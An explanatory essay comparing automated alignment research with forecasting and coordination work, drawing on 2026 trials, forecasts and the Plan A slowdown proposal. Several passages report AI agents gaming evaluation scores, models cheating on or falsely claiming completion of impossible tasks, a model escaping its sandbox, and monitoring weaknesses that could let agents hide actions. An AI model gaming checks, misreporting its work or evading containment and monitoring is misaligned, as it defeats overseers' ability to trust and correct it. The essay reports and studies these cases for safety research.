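Cotra expects AI systems to perform worse the less their work resembles machine learning and software engineering, partly because useful feedback is harder to get. A company can train a model to write code by running the code to see whether it works, or to write policy papers that readers like, but it's much harder to train one to carry out a year-long plan involving thousands of people. In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith compares much of alignment research to biology, physics and computer science. He expects companies to have commercial reasons to make AI good at sciences like these. He also thinks people have a decent record of evaluating work in those fields, or at least a better one than in philosophy and futurism, which long-range forecasting more closely resembles.

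Only part of alignment research resembles machine learning, though. Bowkis and colleagues think hard judgments are more common in alignment research than in capability research, because capability researchers can usually measure what they are trying to improve. Suppose 70% of the time in an alignment project goes to coding and experiments, which AI makes ten times faster, and the other 30% goes to judgments that take people as long as before. The project then takes 0.07 + 0.30, or 37%, of the original time, so it's only 2.7 times faster. Even if the experiments and coding took no time at all, it would be only 3.3 times faster.

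Irving adds that faster experiments may not answer the most important question, which is when current methods will stop working. Experiments on today's models provide some evidence about superintelligence, but less than researchers would like, because AI systems may behave differently once they surpass the people supervising them. AI agents could automate all of the experiments without automating the work of answering that question.

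AI systems may soon make these judgments well too. Irving thinks they will lag on such tasks, but probably by less than a few years, because companies can buy or generate training data for more and more kinds of work. If he is right, AI will get better at the hardest parts of alignment research. But it will also get better at negotiation and policy analysis, which would reduce the advantage the fourth premise depends on.

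In the earlier models, higher productivity justifies a larger share of labor only if one kind of work can largely replace the other. The fourth premise is therefore in tension with the second, that coordination can't replace a missing method. Both can be true if substitution works in only one direction, as when a cheaper alignment method makes an agreement less necessary. An argument that relies on both premises would have to show that substitution usually works this way.

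### Irving's case for theory and automation

Irving cofounded Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to combine alignment theory with large-scale automation. Under the heading "Alignment is not on track", its launch post makes the more cautious claim that it is unclear whether alignment will be ready in time if companies build superintelligence in the next few years. Resolution also expects the companies' experiments to leave people without strong grounds for confidence beforehand. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive in two to three years, although he hopes it will take ten or twenty.

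His pessimism comes partly from his work at DeepMind on Sparrow, a model that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. When the team trained it to write poetry as well, it would readily write racist poems. Irving thinks companies rely too much on good behaviour carrying over from familiar situations to new ones. He accepts that better models may generalise better and that the companies' plans could work, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that they will.

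Companies also plan to use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and Irving doubts that current methods will keep working. One proposal is to have two systems debate a question while a person judges. At OpenAI, he hired the researcher Beth Barnes, who tested the idea with human debaters arguing about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters could win with a false argument so complicated that neither side could locate the flaw. Irving says nobody has a good solution, and that the problem could affect other ways of having AI supervise AI.

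Resolution wants to study such problems partly with mathematics. Researchers could define a simplified model of an AI system that is smarter than its supervisors, then try to prove whether a particular training method would keep it safe. Irving thinks this is the part of alignment research that AI can speed up most, because people can verify a proof without trusting the system that wrote it. AI agents could propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and write proofs, while people concentrated on choosing the right definitions.

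This might not work for two main reasons. Resolution acknowledges that its proofs will be about simplified settings, so a correct proof won't guarantee that a real system is safe. Choosing definitions also takes judgment, and current AI systems have less of it than the best human researchers. Resolution isn't confident that automation will work in time, even if none of the AI systems is scheming. Irving hopes the field has neglected theory so badly that some important results are still easy to find. Researchers might make progress in six months or a year if the main obstacle is finding a good definition, but automation is less likely to be enough if they need decades of deep mathematics.

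### Others who think the technical problem is limiting

Irving has held this view for some time. In TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024), he called alignment solvable but worried that progress was too slow. He also said that AI companies weren't well placed to put safety ahead of economic pressure, even if they wanted to.

Aschenbrenner reached a similar conclusion in 2023. He estimated that about 300 people worked on alignment and at least 100,000 on machine learning. He didn't think the lack of progress showed that alignment was intractable, because the same amount of effort wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4 either. He wanted a billion-dollar research programme on the scale of the Moon landing. But he expected progress to come from experiments and was sceptical of mathematical approaches, so he and Irving would probably give the same AI agents very different tasks.

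*How hard a problem is alignment* compares the work needed with past engineering projects and guesses that alignment is about 10% to 20% done. It proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time. It also warns against leaving AGI to align itself unsupervised, so even this case for faster alignment research limits how far to automate it.

None of these writers compares the value of an extra unit of AI labor spent on alignment with one spent on strategy. They mostly compare alignment with capability research, and several want more time as well as more research. Irving thinks AI companies should already have slowed down. He also thinks many safety researchers at those companies should move to governments, because many people already work on alignment at the companies and governments need technical advice. He was talking about human researchers, and he said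 it would probably be bad if all of them left at once.

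## How well AI systems now do alignment research

The alignment-first view depends partly on AI systems being good at alignment research, which several research groups tested in 2026. Agents did very well when a computer could score their work, but badly when they had to answer an open research question and experts judged the result.

### Fixing failures that benchmarks can measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known alignment failures to fix. One was sycophancy, where a model gives up a true answer because the user disagrees. Another was deception, where a model lies under pressure. The other eight included complying with disguised harmful requests and seeking power. All ten already had benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

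Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on one failure at a time, after four other agents have surveyed the published research. Each of the five picks a training method and writes a short paper on it before seeing any results, so that it can't adjust the explanation afterwards. A monitor, another copy of Claude, reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scores the result. The agents can see one another's scores and code. They keep trying new methods for 48 hours or until the scores stop rising.

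A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closes. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If a method brings no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

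For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced almost all the failures in Petri, a tool for provoking misbehaviour over several turns of conversation.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with people. They recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception,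 and the human researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers had only one attempt, while an agent could see a poor score and change its method. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either damaged the model's other abilities or failed to improve its score. A researcher who had seen such a result might have fixed the problem. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

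The agents' result is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high by luck. Researchers at the leading AI companies might have had better ideas, since they have more time and resources. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can supply promising methods on a scale that people cannot match, and that people can then refine them.

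Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage fees, compared with $150 an hour for Anthropic's human researchers. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding GPUs, which is less than the cost of eight hours of one researcher's time.

Human guidance didn't help the agents either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups reached similar scores. But both groups had read the same survey of published methods, so all of them could draw on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on a single published approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey, the sycophancy score fell from 29% to 21%, although they tried this only once.

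### Aligning a stronger model

In the main experiment, a strong model fixed much weaker ones, but during crunch time, companies would want to use their current models to align stronger successors. Chen and colleagues tested this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives a model before release.

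Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best used about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65% on the Petri tests, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That is impressive for so little data, but the tests covered only the ten failures, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

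Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, which companies often do. They first released the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title describes the evidence better because it drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

### Other trials, and agents that game the score

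Anthropic announced an earlier trial in April 2026, in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 how a weak AI system could train a stronger one. This stands in for people trying to supervise systems smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

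Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000 including computing. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, though another worked on mathematics and failed on coding.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' leading methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. But they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

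Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, an agent discovered that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so it didn't need the weak teacher. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring service by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

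Cheating was rarer in the August study, where the agents never submitted individual answers. Chen and colleagues detected it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to try for a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating they detected, and they note that their agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

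Wen and colleagues argue that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. Agents seem to need human help with this. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents aren't good enough at finding where an AI system has gamed its score.

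*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a third trial, which used an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training). The agent did better than methods that didn't adapt to earlier results. All three trials came from Anthropic or its fellows programme, but their code is public, so other groups can check the results.

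OpenAI made a related claim about capability research in July, saying that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. But OpenAI's 81-page safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention this contribution.

### Open questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, the same model Chen and colleagues tested, on a very different kind of task. They gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data.

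Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional GPU time and full web access to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering without help, except with a bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who gave Kirgis and colleagues a prediction about this before the trial, 9 expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

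The agents' scientific judgment was much worse. Both started with sensible hypotheses that resembled the original authors' early ideas, but they tested these on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them when the results were weak. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent failed to build a detector and then argued that no such detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called "a huge leap".

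The agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback, and those reviewers caught many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the reviewers mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. This might mean that AI systems can already recognise weak research, which would be useful for training better agents. But both papers were weak, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

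Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They tried to correct for this by publishing the reviews and repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made most of the same mistakes. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Opus 4.8 did worse in pilot runs without extended reasoning, so a stronger model may well do better.

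The same model beat the ideas of 28 researchers in one trial and wrote two rejected papers in the other. The trials differed in several ways, including the number of agents on each problem, but the most important difference was probably that Chen and colleagues' agents got a reliable score after every attempt. They could try 150 methods and keep the best, so poor judgment about what to try next mattered little.

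### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith offered an explanation for this difference a year before the first Anthropic trial. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples from alignment | Evidence from the 2026 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | They check whether a measurement improved | Reducing sycophancy, weak-to-strong supervision | Agents beat the human baselines |
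| Normal science | They ask whether the experiments are sound and fit the other data | Testing whether training removes bad behaviour or hides it | Agents did the engineering but experts rejected the papers |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Safety cases, theories of agency, overall strategies | None of the trials tested it |

Whether research counts as normal science depends on what tests are available when people judge it, not on how much thought it takes. Carlsmith points out that Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough but counts as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. A question's status can also change. For example, people once had only theoretical arguments about whether an AI system would pretend to be aligned, but now they can run experiments on it.

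Carlsmith was fairly optimistic about automating normal science in alignment. Researchers can experiment on AI models at the speed of computers and look inside them, which biologists can't do as easily with living things. The experiments also often need less computing power than capability research.

Kirgis and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because the agents couldn't produce good work even though the graders easily recognised bad work. But companies can train agents to improve in a field where experts can reliably tell good work from bad. That training would be slow if every judgment needed an expert who had spent months on the question.

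### Errors that nobody notices

Another problem with conceptual research is that people may not realise the agents have failed. Bowkis and colleagues describe how this could happen even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a company that uses its current AI agents to study the next generation. The company wants an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is scheming. If the probability is low enough, the company deploys the new agents and uses them to assess the generation after that. The researchers assume that the agents at the start of this process are not scheming.

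Some of the work that goes into the assessment is easy to check, such as proofs and code. Other tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus, have no clear rule for success but are still easy to judge. The problem is tasks that are hard to supervise, such as judging what tests on weaker models imply about a stronger one, or deciding which research directions deserve more resources.

Training agents to win human approval on these tasks can make them look much more reliable than they are. Suppose an agent's research contains 100 errors and reviewers catch 80 of them. If training removes nine-tenths of the errors that reviewers catch and none of the others, 28 errors remain, of which reviewers catch 8. Reviewers now find a tenth as many errors as before and may conclude that the agent is very reliable, although they still miss 20 errors.

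Scientists usually discover such mistakes eventually. Physicists believed for much of the 19th century that light travelled through a substance called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. But this takes time, and a company that wrongly judged a very capable system to be safe might not be able to correct its mistake.

Correct research can also add up to a wrong assessment, as in the earlier example of ten papers that share one theory. Automation makes shared assumptions more likely, because agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement among a hundred copies of one agent is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent researchers. Asking an agent to pick a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust its choice.

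A related risk arises when agents start to design the measurements, which people chose in the Anthropic trials. If an agent designed a flawed honesty test and other agents spent months improving scores on it, the flaw would affect all of their results.

This is an argument about future systems, and the trials above don't measure how often such errors occur. Current models do misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. The testers could catch these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, whereas in alignment research nobody would know the answer in advance.

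Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to get agents to do hard-to-supervise tasks well. One is to train them on similar tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of experiments, and hope that the skill carries over. People can't easily check whether it does, because they can't judge the harder task. The other is scalable oversight, the use of AI systems or special procedures to help people supervise work they couldn't judge alone. Most proposals split a hard question into easier ones, but nobody has a good method for combining the answers when they depend on each other.

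They also propose experiments to show how serious the problem is. For example, one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team could look for the errors with AI help. Researchers could also ask agents to continue past projects whose results are known to people but not to the agents.

Carlsmith agrees that writing a safety case is partly conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts without any major conceptual advance. If he is right, people might be able to do the remaining conceptual work themselves at that stage, and the most serious errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe would come later. Carlsmith still expects that aligning superintelligence will take a lot of conceptual research.

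### Which research will speed up first

Capability researchers will also use AI agents, so alignment research has to speed up more than capability research does. Jan Wehner forecast the order in which AI will make ten areas of AI research ten times faster than they are today. He expects most areas of capability research to reach that speedup before most areas of safety research.

Wehner rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as the quality of feedback and how much the work depends on new insights. He combined his ratings with those of three AI models and calculated a weighted average. A higher score means AI should speed up the area sooner.

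| Area | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (the software around a model) | Capability | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capability | 7.09 |
| Producing training data | Capability | 6.22 |
| Training after the initial stage | Capability | 6.21 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability (understanding a model's internal workings) | Safety | 5.53 |
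| Better algorithms for initial training | Capability | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

The average is 6.45 for capability research and 5.21 for safety research. The biggest reason for the gap is that capability research gets better feedback. It also relies more on engineering, has more public data for AI systems to learn from, and is more profitable for companies to automate. Wehner adds that a scheming AI system would have more reason to sabotage safety research.

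Safety research, however, depends more on labor than on large experiments that need a lot of computing power, so extra AI workers should help it more than they help capability research. Initial training relies heavily on computing power, which is also why it is the one capability area that scores below several safety areas.

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and warns that it depends heavily on his choice of weights. In his forecast, if safety research had feedback as good as capability research does, all else equal, the gap between the averages would shrink from 1.24 points to about 0.06. He recommends making more safety problems clearly measurable. The Anthropic trials suggest that this works, at least for failures that researchers already know how to measure.

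A commenter on the forecast argued that capability research will lose some of its advantage once AI systems can do most tasks that take a week. Testing whether a new system is better will then take a long time, while many alignment experiments will still take minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to face a similar problem, because some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Studying them would take many long, expensive runs. The researchers worry that alignment research will therefore improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

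Wehner's low score for alignment theory is compatible with Irving's view that AI can speed up theory more than other parts of the field. Irving was talking about checking proofs, whereas Wehner worries that it's hard to tell whether theorists are making progress on the alignment problem.

### What extra compute buys now

A team with more safety compute can use it today to fix known alignment failures that have good benchmarks. This work takes so little money and compute that the team may run out of benchmarks first. Five agents working for 48 hours on each of the ten failures would cost at most $9,600 in model fees. Training all 1,601 methods in the August study, at about half an hour each, would take about 800 GPU-hours. Running more agents on the same benchmarks would eventually produce little except scores that are higher by chance.

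The team could spend more by working on larger models and longer tasks. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on each of two models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the agents reduced all ten failures together. Working on alignment failures that appear only during days of agent work would take far more compute, and researchers would first need a way to measure them.

With extra compute, a researcher who knows which experiment to run can also have agents write the code, manage the GPUs and repeat the experiment under different conditions. How much useful work this produces depends on how many good experiments researchers can think of and how many results they have time to interpret.

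More compute seems to help very little on open research questions with the models tested so far. In Kirgis and colleagues' main runs, the agents spent less than half of the $3,000 available. GPT-5.6 Sol spent the whole amount in just over two days and still produced a weak paper. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or money would have changed the results much. Better models might change them, so a team could reasonably save some of this work for later.

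Extra compute could even make overall safety assessments worse, because more agents would produce more results for the same reviewers to check in the same time, and more ways for those results to depend on a shared mistake. The team would gain more from having people design new evaluations, with agents helping to build and attack them. Each good evaluation would let agents work efficiently on another alignment problem. Until those evaluations exist, the team could move some agents from alignment research to other work without losing much.

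## The argument for putting forecasting and coordination first

A team that takes agents off alignment research has to find something better for them to do. On the strategy-first view, they should work on forecasts, agreements and plans, because these decide whether anyone uses the alignment results that already exist. The case depends on four premises, which different writers have argued for separately:

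1. Alignment results help only if developers spend labor and computing power on them, and by default developers will spend most of both on stronger models.
2. Somebody has to judge whether an alignment method is good enough for the next system, and that judgment is partly a forecast.
3. Agreements gain time, and time is the largest input to alignment research.
4. Developers and governments that understand their situation better make safer choices.

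### Whether companies will spend their AI labor on safety

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said the companies' safety plan would most likely fail because they assigned too little of their AI labor to safety. She imagined a company with 100,000 AI workers and only 100 of them on safety. Those 100 might be more safety labor than the company has now, she said, but it would be little compared with how fast AI was advancing. She thought it possible but less likely that the plan would fail because alignment turned out to be extremely hard, which was the answer Wiblin had expected.

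Cotra mentions that companies might prefer to use AI labor to build a secret lead over everyone else or to make products that customers want to buy. Societies spend little on biodefence today because few people want to pay for it, and AI labor would also go to what people will pay for. Large companies also find it hard to change direction suddenly, and one that hadn't planned ahead might still be debating the change when the useful period ended. She would therefore like companies to raise safety's share of their internal AI use steadily as models improve, and to report that share.

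How companies use people today is some evidence about how they will use AI. They already employ many researchers with human-level abilities, and most of them work on making models stronger. If a company thinks this is the right use of people, it's unclear why it would assign most of its human-level AI systems to alignment. A company could answer that today's models are far from dangerous and that its priorities will change when they get close. But its nearest rival will probably still be only a few months behind then, so the company will have the same reason not to slow down.

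One objection is that a small share of research labor may be enough for alignment. If a company always gives alignment 5% of its research labor, that 5% will get more done as the company's AI systems improve and multiply. Extra labor may also help alignment more than it helps compute-heavy capability research. If ten times as much labor made alignment research four times faster and capability research only twice as fast, alignment would catch up without any change in its share. However, Wehner's forecast allowed for this effect and still had most capability research speeding up first.

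Companies also have commercial reasons to pay for some alignment research. For example, an AI agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page is hard to sell. But these reasons only apply to failures that customers notice. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to get away with misbehaving would satisfy customers until then, so they would give the company little reason to look for the problem.

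The premise is therefore plausible, but it doesn't show that AI agents can do anything about the problem. Moving one percentage point of the imagined company's labor to safety would multiply its safety workforce by eleven. The chance that a memo or a draft law would persuade its executives to do so is p in the pool model, and it hasn't been measured.

### Judging whether a method is good enough

A developer with an alignment method has to decide whether to build its next system now or wait for a better method. Suppose a company thinks that its current method has a 10% chance of failing catastrophically, and that six more months of research would reduce this to 4%. A less careful rival, whose method has a 30% chance of failing, might build a similar system first if the company waits. If r is the chance that the rival does so, the risk from waiting is

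(1 − r) × 4% + r × 30% = 4% + r × 26%

Waiting is safer when this is less than 10%, which happens when r is below about 23%. Alignment research can help estimate the 10% and the 4%, but estimating r requires forecasting a rival's progress and intentions. Without that forecast, the company can't tell which choice is safer, however good its alignment research is.

An alignment researcher could object that the hardest part of the judgment is still technical. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whom Rodriguez and Cox (2026) interviewed, points out that a capable misaligned system might realise it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to. Developers have no test that would reliably reveal such a failure. Forecasters without technical evidence about the system would only be guessing, so better tests might improve the estimate more than better forecasters would.

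Much of the evidence forecasters need is inside the AI companies, and getting it out takes policy work and negotiation. Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Cotra would prefer them to publish their best internal scores every three months, so that a company couldn't quietly use a much stronger model than the public knew about. She also wants to know whether a model has ever lied about something important and covered it up, and what share of code changes AI both wrote and reviewed, which would show how much companies are relying on it. She would rather companies published this information than sent it only to a government office, where a small staff might not interpret it quickly or persuade anyone to act.

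Total research transparency is the most ambitious version of this idea. The post *total research transparency would be nice* argues that if companies had to show how they train their models, outside experts could object as soon as a company broke the spirit of its own principles. Researchers at rival companies would be especially useful, since they have the expertise and a motive to find faults. According to the post, though, governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to agree.

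Companies now mostly make the judgment themselves. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

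### Buying time

The most detailed plan for gaining time is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project calls this Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), whose author wrote part of the plan, explains how the agreement could work between governments that don't trust each other. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could order these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would help to find the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that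 the governments could locate 98.5% of chips. They would move these into licensed data centres, where each country could monitor what the other was doing.

The monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

Under the agreement, both countries would gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s with systems about as good as the best human experts. These systems would work inside heavily guarded data centres while AI systems from other companies and countries monitored them. Their main tasks would include making themselves more trustworthy and then solving alignment for superintelligence.

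Kokotajlo argues that three months would not be enough to do this, because developers may have to stop and restart training several times on the way to superintelligence, and safe training may take longer than unsafe training. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short if people did all the research, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people might finish in a few years.

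At that speed, AI researchers could do 25 years of thinking in three months, but they would still have to wait for training runs, long experiments and human decisions. If each round of training a model, testing it and deciding what to change took three months, they would complete one round in three months and 40 in ten years, no matter how fast they thought. This is the strongest reason to treat time as a separate input that extra agents can't replace.

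Plan A would use the time it gained mostly for AI labor, and Astral Codex Ten imagines tens of billions of researcher-years going into alignment. The plan is therefore clearer support for giving strategy work automated labor early than for giving it a large share.

### Objections to relying on an agreement

The most obvious objection is that the American and Chinese governments won't agree. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, includes the criticisms that America would never do it and that China wouldn't either. The plan's authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would still be about 15%.

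An unlikely agreement can still be worth working on. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% without an agreement and 15% with one, and strategy work raises the chance of an agreement from 10% to 11%. The overall risk then falls by 0.45 percentage points. To do as much good, alignment research would have to reduce the risk without an agreement from 60% to 59.5%. But it's unclear whether any number of AI agents could raise the chance of an agreement by a full percentage point, because an agreement depends so heavily on a few political leaders.

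Agreements also depend on how fast people can think and negotiate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) asks what would happen if a century of technological change took a decade while people thought no faster than they do now. It compares this to the 20th century happening to people who were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision in 24 hours would have been far riskier. AI advisers might help leaders decide faster, but people would still need time to think and institutions would still have their schedules.

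During crunch time, a thousand agents could draft agreements much faster than officials could read them, so most of that labor would be wasted. Kokotajlo expects coordination to resemble the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, when their staffs were in constant contact even though the governments spied on each other. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side talking every day. AI agents could prepare material for them, but the number of officials would limit how many agents were useful.

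Another objection is that an agreement about data centres might not be enough. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers would probably find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware that no inspector could find. Others replied that Plan A also tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms, and that most such discoveries depend on large amounts of computing power. The commenter wanted governments to stop researchers from publishing their methods, whereas Plan A requires companies to publish them. Another participant thought that restricting publication would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases. Gaining time by restricting publication could therefore make it harder to judge whether a method is good enough.

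Even a successful agreement would not last forever. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, while the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before New START expired in 2026. Hidden chips and cheaper hardware would also make cheating more dangerous over time. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

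### Whether better-informed developers choose differently

Events in 2026 provide a partial test of whether companies act differently when they learn more. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again after the September incident. These pauses suggest that companies respond to evidence about their own systems, at least for a few weeks.

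But OpenAI was responding to failures that had already happened, such as a model escaping, and didn't need a forecast to learn of them. The pauses are therefore at least as strong an argument for research on finding failures as for strategy work. The September pause also lasted less than a month.

Anthropic's delay to its next model is better evidence for the premise, because Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it. He said the company wanted a higher standard of safety for the next generation than it had yet reached. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), more than 100 employees are joining the dozens who have already moved to safety and related work, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. However, smaller-scale research is continuing, which will make up some of the lost time. This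 is also the company's own account of its motives, published 11 days after it listed on the stock market.

The main objection to the premise is that leaders may already understand the risk and race anyway. In July, senior employees at several leading companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On 12 September, the four biggest companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 30 November, several companies called for limits again. Amodei wanted Congress to consider making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be.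 Yet Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) found that the 11 weeks between Amodei's two essays had produced no new laws or real enforcement, while the models had become more powerful.

The earlier calculation shows why knowing more might not be enough to make a company wait. Suppose the company discovers that its current method has a 20% chance of failing, not 10%. Waiting is now safer if the rival's chance of overtaking is below about 62%, compared with 23% before. A company that puts this chance at 40% should now wait instead of going ahead. A company that puts it at 70% should still go ahead, even if it cares only about preventing a catastrophe, and one that also cares about profits has more reason to do so.

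A company in that position needs a lower chance of being overtaken, and only an agreement or a law is likely to lower it. So the evidence from 2026 makes coordination look more valuable than forecasting, at least for the leading companies. A team that accepted the strategy-first view might reasonably have its agents spend less time predicting AI's dangers and more time working out how companies could slow down together.

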